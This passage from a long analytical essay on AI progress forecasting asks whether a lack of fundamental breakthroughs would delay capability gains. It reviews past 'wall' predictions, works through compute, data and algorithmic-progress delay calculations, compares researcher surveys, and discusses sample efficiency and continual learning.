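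Both winters fit the argument that a research slowdown delays practical progress, since the methods had reached their limits and nothing replaced them for years. But disappointing practical results also slowed research, because they led sponsors to cut budgets.

### Worn-out ideas, 2017–2019

Somers's essay appeared in September 2017, at the height of excitement about deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. He argued that nearly every recent success depended on backpropagation, then a 31-year-old technique, and that AI might be near a plateau if researchers had already got most of what they could out of it. His examples of how little the systems understood included a program that had captioned a picture of a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. Hinton also told Axios that month that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and wanted a new path,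 according to Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*.

In January 2018, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". His paper, *Deep Learning*, quotes François Chollet, then at Google, who thought that vision and speech recognition had reached diminishing returns in 2016 and 2017. Marcus listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, some with good experimental support. In one study he cites, adding distracting sentences to passages cut the average accuracy of 16 question-answering systems from 75% to 36%.

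Chollet was probably right that gains on the established tests were getting harder to achieve. But Google's team had published the transformer in June 2017, before either article appeared, and developers still train the leading models with backpropagation. Much of the apparent limit of neural networks came from training them on hand-labelled examples.

Marcus discussed a proposal by LeCun and others to avoid the need for labeled data by training networks to predict the next frame of a video. He thought this useful but doubted that it would solve the main problems. Chatbots are pretrained in much the same way, by predicting the next word of a text. Within five years, they could answer everyday questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. When Marcus wrote, nobody had even tried to tackle such questions with deep learning, as far as he knew.

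Other weaknesses on Marcus's list have lasted longer, including how hard large networks are to interpret and how much data they need. He also expected deep learning to remain useful. His main claim was that deep learning needs other techniques to reach AGI, and progress short of AGI can't refute that.

*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compares Marcus's review to one that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote earlier in the same dispute. Dreyfus criticised AI based on hand-written rules, and that approach did stall. Both men identified real weaknesses, so a list of weaknesses is poor evidence of when a method will stop improving.

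Some researchers who disliked the field's narrow focus on deep learning still expected deep learning to keep succeeding for a long time. In Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris*, from August 2019, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos complained that people were neglecting other ideas because everybody wanted to work on deep learning. Yet he thought it could produce another 20 years of advances on its own.

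On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work that researchers had already published. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts this prediction as correct because large language models took over public attention in 2023, six years after the transformer paper. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models.

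His timing was impressive, but a language model is a deep neural network, so it isn't really "beyond deep learning". On a strict reading, the forecast could still come true by the end of 2027, but practical progress continued in the meantime.

### The cost of computing, 2019–2022

Other warnings were about computing costs and hardware limits. Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice president for AI, said in 2019 that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year. Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP* reports him saying that an experiment might cost seven figures but could not reach nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that". He added that the field would hit a wall, and in many ways already had. In VentureBeat's *Facebook VP AI has a compute dependency problem* (2019), he made the milder prediction that compute would grow by less than tenfold a year. That November, Naveen Rao of Intel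 warned in BigDATAwire's *Deep Learning Has Hit a Wall, Intel’s Rao Says* (2019) that networks were growing too fast for hardware to keep up.

Pesenti's milder prediction came true. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. His stronger prediction quickly failed. *When will we spend enough to train transformative AI* estimates that the largest models of 2023 each cost nine figures to train (more than $100 million). Brooks now says new models cost billions.

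Thompson and his co-authors tried to calculate where the wall was. From 1,058 papers, they estimated how much more computing power researchers had used as error rates fell on five kinds of task. For ImageNet, the image-recognition test on which AlexNet had made its name, they found that the compute needed grew with about the ninth power of performance. A cruder measure, based on the hardware and training time that each paper reported, gave a power of about 14:

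extra compute needed = (old error / new error)¹⁴

The best error rate at the time was 11.5%. Cutting it to 5% would take (11.5 / 5)¹⁴, or roughly 100,000 times as much compute. They estimated that training such a model would cost around $100 billion, and they didn't expect anyone to spend that. They concluded that deep learning would need a fundamental redesign to make it cheaper, or researchers would have to move to other kinds of machine learning.

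The warning was fairly accurate for ImageNet itself. CoCa, a Google model from 2022, still misclassified 9% of the pictures, though errors in the test's own labels account for some of that. The warning did badly as a forecast about AI in general, because it assumed that methods would stay the same. Thompson and colleagues had themselves estimated that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, or about 2.15-fold a year. With compute also growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow almost 11-fold a year and increase 100,000-fold in about five years. Developers also lost interest in ImageNet and put their compute into language models, which could do many things that the five benchmarks didn't measure.

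*AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), projected that if training compute kept growing at its earlier rate, training one leading model would cost more than the annual output of the United States by June 2026. Even if the compute available per dollar doubled every four years, the cost would pass that level by November 2026. CSET concluded that the trend could not continue because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models were hard to spread across many processors. It thought better algorithms and hardware were unlikely to compensate fully for slower growth in compute, and expected researchers to turn to specialised systems such as AlphaFold.

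The trend did break. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that compute for the largest models appeared to grow more slowly from the start of the 2020s, though the break may have come before 2020. By CSET's figures, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had eight years earlier, an increase of 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI gives about the same rate for the period since, so the tenfold pace must have ended before CSET wrote.

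The expected move away from scale did not happen. The same summary suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. By January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total in May at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, funded by hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year. CSET was right that the growth rate had to fall, but it greatly underestimated how much companies would spend even as growth slowed.

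More recently, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that compute growth will slow because data centres and chip factories take years to build. This constraint is more specific than the cost limits of 2019, but using it to forecast a slowdown in capability would require the same assumption, that methods don't improve enough to compensate.

### The end of pretraining, 2024–2025

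In November 2024, leaked reports suggested that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Every's *Is AI Progress Hitting a Wall?* (2024) accepted that pretraining seemed to be reaching diminishing returns, but compared AI to a toddler who has stopped getting much better at walking and is now learning to talk. That December, Sutskever told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as developers knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

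The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl published an essay on whether AI progress was slowing. Willison (2024) recounts in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that no laboratory had made a convincing leap in the nearly two years since GPT-4. Companies had started to rely on letting models compute for longer before answering. The three expected this to help with mathematics and programming, where answers are clearly right or wrong, but found it hard to see how it could make a big difference to writing or translation. They also advised readers to give less weight to the views of people inside the companies, who have a commercial interest in optimism.

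Returns to pretraining had probably slowed, but reasoning models were already becoming the main source of gains. OpenAI had released an early version of o1 in September, two months before the leaks. It announced o3, a much stronger successor, the day after Willison posted his summary.

GPT-5 caused another round of disappointment in August 2025. Many people had expected a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the new model seemed like a modest improvement. This was partly because OpenAI had released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its customers had already seen much of the gain.

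### Capability after the warnings

Three measures record what happened next. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale in the same way as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The other two are METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate and FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of very difficult research-level mathematics problems.

| Measure | GPT-4, March 2023 | Summer 2025 | 2026 |
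|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, best score | 125.8 | 150 (GPT-5) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| METR 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes (GPT-5) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, best score | not yet published | about 5% | 97.6% on a corrected set (GPT-6 Astra, September) |

On the ECI, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The best score therefore rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, 12 from o1 to GPT-5, and 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. These rates depend heavily on which models start and end each period, and Epoch AI's own trend line rises a steady 14 points a year from September 2024. Still, they suggest that progress really had been slower in the period the critics of late 2024 were describing, though the critics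 were wrong to expect the slower pace to continue.

METR's measure has reached its ceiling. METR fits a curve to a model's success on tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model that completes most of the longest tasks fails too rarely for METR to locate that length. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls any result above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Since spring 2026, nobody has been able to use this measure to tell whether the trend has slowed or sped up. The 214-minute figure for GPT-5 comes from a January 2026 table, published before METR made a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%.

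The first FrontierMath score was on the original 50 Tier 4 problems, and the second was on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors can explain very little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would mean solving only about 9% of the rest. GPT-6 Astra later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated (reported by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026), so this is another test that can no longer show further progress.

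Capability kept rising without a replacement for the transformer. But FrontierMath problems have checkable answers, and METR's tasks come mostly from software work. Narayanan and his co-authors had expected longer reasoning to help in these areas, so these results don't refute their doubts about writing and translation.

### The dates that optimists missed

Optimists have made bad predictions too, most famously about self-driving cars. Brooks keeps a list, collected in 2017, of 20 forecasts by industry executives of when such cars would arrive. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and all were wrong. By his reading, none of those 18 has come true even late, because the robotaxis now in service still depend on people who can help them remotely.

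That judgement is strict, since at the end of 2025 Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, was carrying paying passengers in five US cities with nobody in the driver's seat. But the cars do rely on the remote help. During a power cut in San Francisco that December, they sent staff requests to confirm what to do at traffic lights that had gone dark. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in summer 2026 that he expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of the year, but noted that it had withdrawn from freeways in May after several safety incidents.

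Self-driving cars fell years behind schedule while neural networks were improving quickly, so frequent research advances don't guarantee that a particular application will arrive on time. Someone who thinks a research slowdown would delay practical progress could say that self-driving needed a fundamental advance that never came. But the remaining work may have been mostly engineering and handling rare situations, which takes years whatever researchers discover.

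In 2018, Marcus warned that if driverless cars disappointed people, funding for the whole field could fall sharply, as it had after the Lighthill report. The cars did disappoint, and General Motors suspended its robotaxi service, Cruise, in late 2023 and closed it a year later. But investment in AI rose enormously over the same years because language models attracted investors. One application can now fail badly without causing a loss of funding across the field, at least while another is succeeding.

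### What the failed warnings prove

The failure of recent warnings is weaker evidence against a future slowdown than it appears. All of them came during a single boom, and most failed because of the same few developments, chiefly the transformer and the investment that followed it, so they are closer to one or two independent tests than to half a dozen. Someone who dismissed every pessimist during the expert-systems boom would also have been right for several years, until 1987.

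From 2019 to 2022, critics said that compute could not keep growing fast enough, but companies got past the predicted limits by spending more money and refining existing methods. This counts against one part of the argument, the premise that practical progress needs a steady supply of fundamental advances.

The episode of late 2024 is harder to interpret. Returns to pretraining fell, but progress continued because a new training method arrived. If reasoning models are a fundamental advance, continued progress depended on one, which is compatible with the argument's second premise. If they are only a refinement, the episode counts against that premise, because a refinement was enough to sustain progress. Epoch AI attributes most of the acceleration since 2024 to reasoning models, so progress would probably have been noticeably slower without them.

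OpenAI had been working on reasoning before the disappointing reports about Orion, so the arrival of reasoning models wasn't pure luck. A company that spends billions on training has good reason to look for alternatives before its main method weakens. Researchers in the 1970s had no comparable budget and no customers to pay for the search. Today's companies can afford to investigate many more ideas, though none is guaranteed to work.

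Brooks also thinks the high cost of current models gives people a strong incentive to replace today's artificial neurons, the way networks organise them and the methods that train them. He expects several candidates by 2036 but no clear winner. If he is right, developers will have to get another nine years of progress from descendants of the present approach, or capability will stall.

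## Whether compute and data can make up for missing breakthroughs

If fundamental advances stopped, developers could still train models with more chips and better data. Those who expect a delay argue that these cannot replace new ideas over the period in question. A short calculation shows roughly how much time is at stake.

### A calculation of the delay

The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's best models have. If training compute grows by a factor of c each year and software progress adds a factor of s, the wait is

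years = ln(1,000) / (ln c + ln s)

Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* lets the user choose assumptions about investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the compute that a transformative model would require. It then gives a probability of transformative AI for each year.

If compute grows fivefold a year and software progress is threefold a year, the wait is 6.91 / (1.61 + 1.10), or about 2.6 years. The table also includes a case where software progress is tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess. "Halves" means that the logarithm of the growth rate halves, so threefold a year becomes 1.7-fold and tenfold becomes 3.2-fold.

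| Software progress at first | If it continues | If it halves | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 2.6 years | 3.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 10× a year | 1.8 years | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |

Halving software progress delays the capability by eight or nine months. Stopping that progress entirely delays the capability by 21 months in the first case and two and a half years in the second. The argument for delay doesn't require a complete stop, since refinements and better data would continue even if fundamental advances did not. Its supporters probably have something closer to the middle column in mind.

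The faster someone thinks algorithms have been improving, the longer the delay they should expect if new ideas run out. Someone who thinks algorithms improve tenfold a year expects the capability sooner than someone who thinks they improve threefold, but would have to push that forecast back further.

The delay also grows with the amount of effective compute the capability requires. If it needed a million times more, every figure in the table would double, and a complete stop in software progress that had been threefold per year would cause a delay of three and a half years. If it needed only 100 times more, the same stop would cause a delay of 14 months. Nobody knows how much something like an automated researcher would require. Even with no slowdown, the wait is 1.7 years for a 100-fold requirement and 3.4 years for a 10,000-fold one, so uncertainty about the requirement affects the estimated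 wait about as much as whether software progress stops.

All of this assumes that existing methods would eventually reach the capability with enough compute. If they can't, the capability will be delayed until researchers find the missing idea.

### Software progress that depends on compute

The calculation also treats compute and software progress as independent, which they aren't. Part of measured software progress comes from the transformer, an old advance whose benefit grows with the size of training runs. That part continues without new ideas, but it slows if compute growth slows.

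Nobody has measured how large this part is for current methods. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress would "perhaps" be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. If that guess is right, threefold software progress is a 1.7-fold gain from new ideas and better data multiplied by a 1.7-fold gain from larger training runs. If the new ideas and better data stopped but compute kept growing fivefold a year, the gain from larger training runs would continue. The wait would then be 3.2 years instead of 4.3, and the delay eight months instead of 21.

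That result holds only if the 1,000-fold requirement comes from a historical trend that includes older methods. A scaling law for today's transformers already includes their gains from scale, so if the requirement comes from such a law, only the 1.7-fold gain from new ideas and data should count as software progress. The wait is then 3.2 years if new ideas and data keep coming and 4.3 years if they stop, a delay of 13 months. In both cases, scale dependence means that a shortage of ideas causes a shorter delay than the simple calculation implies.

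A compute shortage delays progress more when software gains depend on growing compute. If training compute stopped growing but software progress continued at threefold a year, the 1,000-fold gain would take 6.3 years. If half of that software progress depended on growing compute, it would take 12.6 years. Gundlach and colleagues warn that energy limits, chip supplies or regulation may therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially.

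They add that limits on compute make scale-dependent advances harder to spot, and that some methods might perform worse than the alternatives until developers scale them up. A company with a fixed budget would therefore get less from the advances it knows about and might overlook new ones.

If the benefits of the largest advances appear only at scale, having more researchers will help less than CSET hoped unless some of them can use very large machines. That weakens a common recommendation, which CSET made when it advised governments to prepare for slower compute growth by training and retaining more researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. CSET also wanted researchers with small and moderate budgets to be able to contribute.

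### How long compute can keep growing

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), citing Epoch AI, reports that the computation a dollar buys grows only about 1.3-fold a year. To increase training compute fivefold each year, a company therefore has to spend about 3.8 times as much each year, or less if it trains for longer or uses its chips more fully.

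At that rate, a developer that spent $1 billion on a training run in 2026 would need $57 billion for one in 2029 and about $220 billion in 2030. The whole industry currently invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI computing, and that money also pays for experiments and for serving customers. Fivefold growth could continue until 2030 only if AI revenue grew enough to justify that spending.

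The number of chips in the world is a less immediate limit. Epoch AI put the total in May 2026 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, each of which can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If all of them trained one model for three months at 40% of that speed, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁸ operations. That is about 600 times Forethought's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP for today's largest training runs, enough for four more years of fivefold annual growth with no new chips. No developer could come close to this, because the chips belong to many companies, sit in different data centres and are mostly busy with other work. But developers could probably raise training compute for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips.

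It is hard to say how long they could do so, because there are no public estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026. If the largest run actually used 10²⁷ FLOP, the four years would shrink to two and a half. For the same reason, Epoch AI's fivefold trend is least certain for the most recent models, and a slowdown that began this year might not show in it yet.

A company can raise money for more compute within weeks, but power stations and grid connections take years. AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory, which is in short supply, and new memory factories take years to build. Decisions that companies have already made therefore largely determine how much compute they will have in 2028. Compute can still grow quickly despite these lead times if companies ordered enough in advance, but a company that ordered too little will find it hard to catch up.

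Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects appreciable slowing from 2027. The exact year should be treated with caution, since CSET also expected compute growth to falter and greatly underestimated how much companies would spend. But CSET's mistake doesn't justify expecting fivefold growth to continue indefinitely, because each further year requires almost four times the spending of the year before.

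*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute has recently grown 4.5-fold a year and assumes a more moderate average of 2.5-fold a year over the coming decade, which would still be a 10,000-fold increase. The table below repeats the illustration for that rate and for 1.3-fold growth a year, which developers would get from better hardware if they stopped increasing their spending.

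| Growth in training compute | Software at 3× continues | Software at 3× halves | Software at 10× continues | Software at 10× halves | Software stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 2.6 years | 3.2 years | 1.8 years | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 2.5× a year | 3.4 years | 4.7 years | 2.1 years | 3.3 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.3× a year | 5.1 years | 8.5 years | 2.7 years | 4.9 years | 26 years |

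Whether slower compute growth or slower software progress causes the longer delay depends on the assumed rate of software progress. If software progress is threefold a year, a fall in compute growth to 2.5-fold a year delays the capability by about ten months, slightly more than halving software progress would. If software progress is tenfold a year, the same fall in compute growth delays the capability by less than five months, while halving software progress delays it by nine.

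The two slowdowns together cause a longer delay than the sum of their separate effects. If software progress starts at threefold, they delay the capability by 26 months together, while the separate delays add up to only 18. Compute makes up for missing ideas much better when it is growing fast, so a shortage of breakthroughs would delay progress more in the 2030s than in the early 2020s.

These figures leave out scale dependence. If half of software progress depends on compute growth, the 3.4 years in the second row become 3.9, and the 7.5 years become 5.6.

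### The supply of text

These calculations don't treat data separately, but larger training runs usually need more of it. Under the Chinchilla correction, text should grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, text should grow about 2.2-fold. At that rate, a developer that now trains on 10 trillion tokens would need as much text as Mohri and colleagues' 240-trillion-token web archive contains in about four years.

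The usable supply of text could run out sooner, since much of the archive is repetitive or poorly written. It could also last longer, since Mohri and colleagues' larger models benefited from text that developers usually discard. Software progress also helps, because better methods often need less text and less compute for the same result.

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

- **Quantity:** a developer needs more of what it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding problems of the same difficulty.
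- **Quality:** a developer has examples of a skill, but they show it performed badly or at too low a level.
- **Coverage:** a developer has no examples of a skill at all. The web contains many finished financial spreadsheets, for instance, but few records of how an analyst built one step by step.

Forethought thinks that shortages of data, in both quantity and quality, are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. Companies have responded by paying for data. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models that its systems can learn from. Data suppliers such as Scale AI have moved from casual workers to people with professional credentials. Others, including the start-up Mechanize, turn real software into reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that are scored automatically.

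Another option is synthetic data, which is training text written by an AI model. Developers can generate any amount of it, but Forethought notes that models often learn less from it than from human writing, and that training on synthetic text alone often works less well than mixing in some human text. Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because it can produce solutions better than any human example, if they can be checked.

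Forethought thinks that the limited supply of good web text slowed progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning hid the effect by keeping up the overall pace. This offers only limited reassurance about a slowdown in breakthroughs, because a new training method, not simply more compute, made up for the missing text.

In the September 2026 experiment on model recipes and datasets, data accounted for about two-thirds of the yearly gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same split applied to threefold software progress, stopping improvements in data would delay the illustrative capability by 11 months, while stopping improvements in model recipes would delay it by five. These figures could be far off for the leading companies' much larger models, but they suggest that a shortage of good data could be as damaging as a shortage of ideas.

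### Data limits once AI does the research

Forethought's main argument concerns what it calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve software at an accelerating rate with little additional compute. Critics object that this would need more data than anyone could supply. Forethought replies that running more experiments doesn't require more data, because experiments can reuse the same data. But it expects two other data problems to slow the process.

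Data gets harder to improve once it exceeds the level of top human experts. Up to that point, developers can filter out bad text or hire people who already have the skill. Beyond it, AI systems have to create better examples than any that exist, by thinking for a long time about each one or by designing harder tasks with checkable answers. Forethought says that data in some fields is already close to this level, and considers it plausible that software progress in those fields hasn't slowed. If it hasn't, this difficulty probably has only a small effect.

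The other problem is that AI systems could be worse at working with a method they invent than with the one it replaces. Today's models work well with the transformer because they were trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. No such material would exist for a newly invented replacement. Developers could have AI systems write it, but this would take extra compute and time, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". The tax would apply to any fundamental advance that AI systems discovered while they still needed far more examples than people do.

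Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by a similar amount. If three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 7.5 months, so each step is still shorter than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

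The conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same size. If each step made the data for the next one much harder to produce, the steps might stop getting shorter. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap but has no measurements, since nobody has yet observed AI research under these conditions.

Forethought concedes that data shortages "might significantly delay" the initial automation of AI research, though it has studied this stage less closely. This concession matters more to the question of delay than Forethought's main conclusion. Code is plentiful, but there are few records of people showing good judgement about which experiment to run. If skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer poorly to new tasks, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build separate environments for most parts of the researchers' work. They would have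 to do this before any explosion began, so an automated researcher could arrive later than optimists predict even if Forethought is right about the explosion.

### How researchers rate the inputs

For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts surveyed 738 machine-learning researchers who had published at two major conferences, each of whom answered a random subset of the questions. One set of questions asked almost exactly what would have happened with fewer new ideas. Respondents had to imagine that the previous decade had gone differently and estimate how much less progress there would have been in AI capabilities.

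| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Hardware costs fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much work on training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |

Respondents to the question about algorithms were invited to think of "conceptual insights being half as frequent", which is close to the slowdown in the argument for delay. Their median answer was a loss of half of all progress. In the illustrative calculation, halving software progress slows the growth of effective compute by only 20% if the starting rate of software progress is threefold, or 29% if it is tenfold.

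If compute, algorithms and data added up on a logarithmic scale, halving all three would reduce progress by 50% in total. Respondents' median estimates for the three add up to 160%. One explanation is that respondents think the inputs depend on each other, so that faster chips are of little use without matching methods and datasets. If they are right, the illustrative calculation understates the delay.

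Another explanation is that respondents gave rough impressions without working out what they implied. Their answer on funding suggests this. Halving every budget would halve compute once without changing its growth rate, which in the calculation delays progress by about three months. The respondents' answer, 35% of a decade's progress, is equivalent to three and a half years. Funding also pays for researchers and experiments, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

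AI Impacts asked about the same five inputs again in October 2023, in a larger survey with 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that cheaper computing again came out as the most important, but algorithms were now among the least important, along with researcher effort. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may have changed people's minds about the value of scale, though the second survey also drew on more conferences. More respondents than expected answered 0% or 100%, so the organisers suspected that some had misunderstood the question. The answers are so unstable that they support little more than the view that all five inputs mattered.

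Researchers have also misjudged how long compute would keep growing rapidly. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), just over half of the experts surveyed thought that unlimited computing power would at least double the rate of progress in AI research. The same group put the probability at more than 75% that compute would keep growing for ten years at the pace OpenAI researchers had reported in 2018, about tenfold a year. Growth fell below that pace within a few years.

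Believing that new ideas are important does not seem to make researchers expect a delay. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports when respondents to the AI Impacts surveys thought machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022, the median respondent said that half as many insights would have halved progress, and the combined forecast was 2059. In the December 2024 survey, the forecast was 2042.

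A small online poll from October 2026 shows the same combination of views. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined less strictly than the AI Impacts surveys define their milestone. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% thought current methods are sufficient. Yet 66% said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% think both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is here or at most five years away.

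## Whether current methods lack something only a new idea can supply

The case for delay is strongest if current methods can't produce some ability at any price a company could pay. The estimated delays so far, from a few months to a few years, would then not apply, because nobody can use trends in chips or spending to predict when someone will find the missing idea.

Some well-known remarks sound like the claim that current methods lack something only a new idea can supply, but are weaker. In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that researchers can still find an architecture "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as a retreat from Altman's statement fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The transformer's measured advantage over the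 LSTM is that it needs less compute, about 350 times less at the 2023 frontier by Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. Someone can expect another gain of that size and still think today's architecture would reach the same point later, with more compute. LeCun's claim that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI is stronger, and defending it requires explaining what the models lack.

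### Learning from little data

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to become competent at something. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a person who takes in about 2,000 words an hour reaches adulthood after roughly 200 million tokens. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the difference close to a million-fold, though his figures give 50,000-fold for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000-fold for 100 trillion.

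Models need part of that data because they cover a range of subjects that no adult knows, such as dozens of languages along with tax law and organic chemistry. Patel's better evidence is the amount of expert work needed to add one more skill to a model already trained on the web. AI companies buy demonstrations of tasks as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files, and by his account each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. An educated person can learn a new programming language with far less help.

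Patel argues against the reply that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us, because the human genome is too small to store a trained network. It holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. Evolution may still have found good goals and settings for learning. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel that evolution could explain why people see and move so well. But our ancestors did no programming or mathematics, so the speed at which people learn these suggests that they have a better way of learning.

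Knowledge gained in childhood also explains some of the difference. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that its objects, ladders and hazards looked unfamiliar. Players took less than two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the altered one. A network that starts with random parameters has no prior knowledge to draw on, so learning any game is somewhat like learning the altered one.

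Another reply is that people also learn from everything they see and hear, which Patel estimates at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. But he points out that people born blind or deaf miss much of this and are just as intelligent.

The most technical reply concerns size. Larger models need less data to reach the same error, and Patel reckons that the brain has 100 trillion connections where a leading model has about 5 trillion parameters. The Chinchilla team's scaling law, with N parameters and D training tokens, shows how far that could go:

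error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

If a developer splits a compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens, the parameter term is 0.28 / 0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the error. That term changes slowly with data, so the developer could use about 8.5 times less text. Patel puts the figure at about ten. Both figures are far too small for size alone to close a many-thousandfold gap.

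That limit applies to networks trained in the usual way. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes training extremely large networks with very large parameter updates, so that they memorise little and settle late on solutions that generalise well. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that it works at the scale of a language model.

Games provide firmer evidence. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns an internal model of a game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play per game, its median score on a standard set of Atari games was 29% above the human baseline, though it still did badly on some games that require long exploration. So in a small environment, developers can use extra computation to make a system learn from less data. No one has built an internal model of this kind that covers as much as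 a language model does.

### Learning after release

Developers freeze a language model's parameters when training ends. The model can use the text in its context, including its own notes, but a month of work on a company's accounts leaves its parameters unchanged. Continual learning would update them from experience during use.

Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's o1 and left the company in January 2026, considers models' inability to learn from mistakes a barrier to AGI. "There isn't a very good mechanism for a model to update its beliefs" after a failure, he says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. He once expected scaling reinforcement learning to lead directly to AGI, but changed his mind when it proved less powerful than he had hoped. He still doesn't expect a long delay, and thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2029, according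 to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*.

Sutskever gives continual learning an even larger role. He says a human being doesn't qualify as an AGI by the usual definition, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by learning on the job. He pictures a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old that companies would send to learn programming or medicine.

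Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised a more basic objection on Patel's podcast in September 2025. He argued that language models learn to imitate what people write and have no goal in the world to check their output against, so nothing that happens can count as a surprise for them to learn from. He would rather build agents that keep learning by trial and error for as long as they run. His support is awkward for people who distrust scaling, because he also wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, the 2019 essay that Transformer cites for the view that general methods with a lot of computation usually beat hand-designed ones.

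Dario Amodei, of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might turn out not to be a barrier. Pretraining and reinforcement learning give models broad skills, and models can already read a long manual or a whole codebase at the start of a job. Leading companies also release new models every few months, and can use what they learned from the old models' failures to improve the new ones. Updating models this way is slower than learning on the job, and no public study compares a model with a year's worth of notes to an employee with a year's experience.

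### Problems unlike the training data

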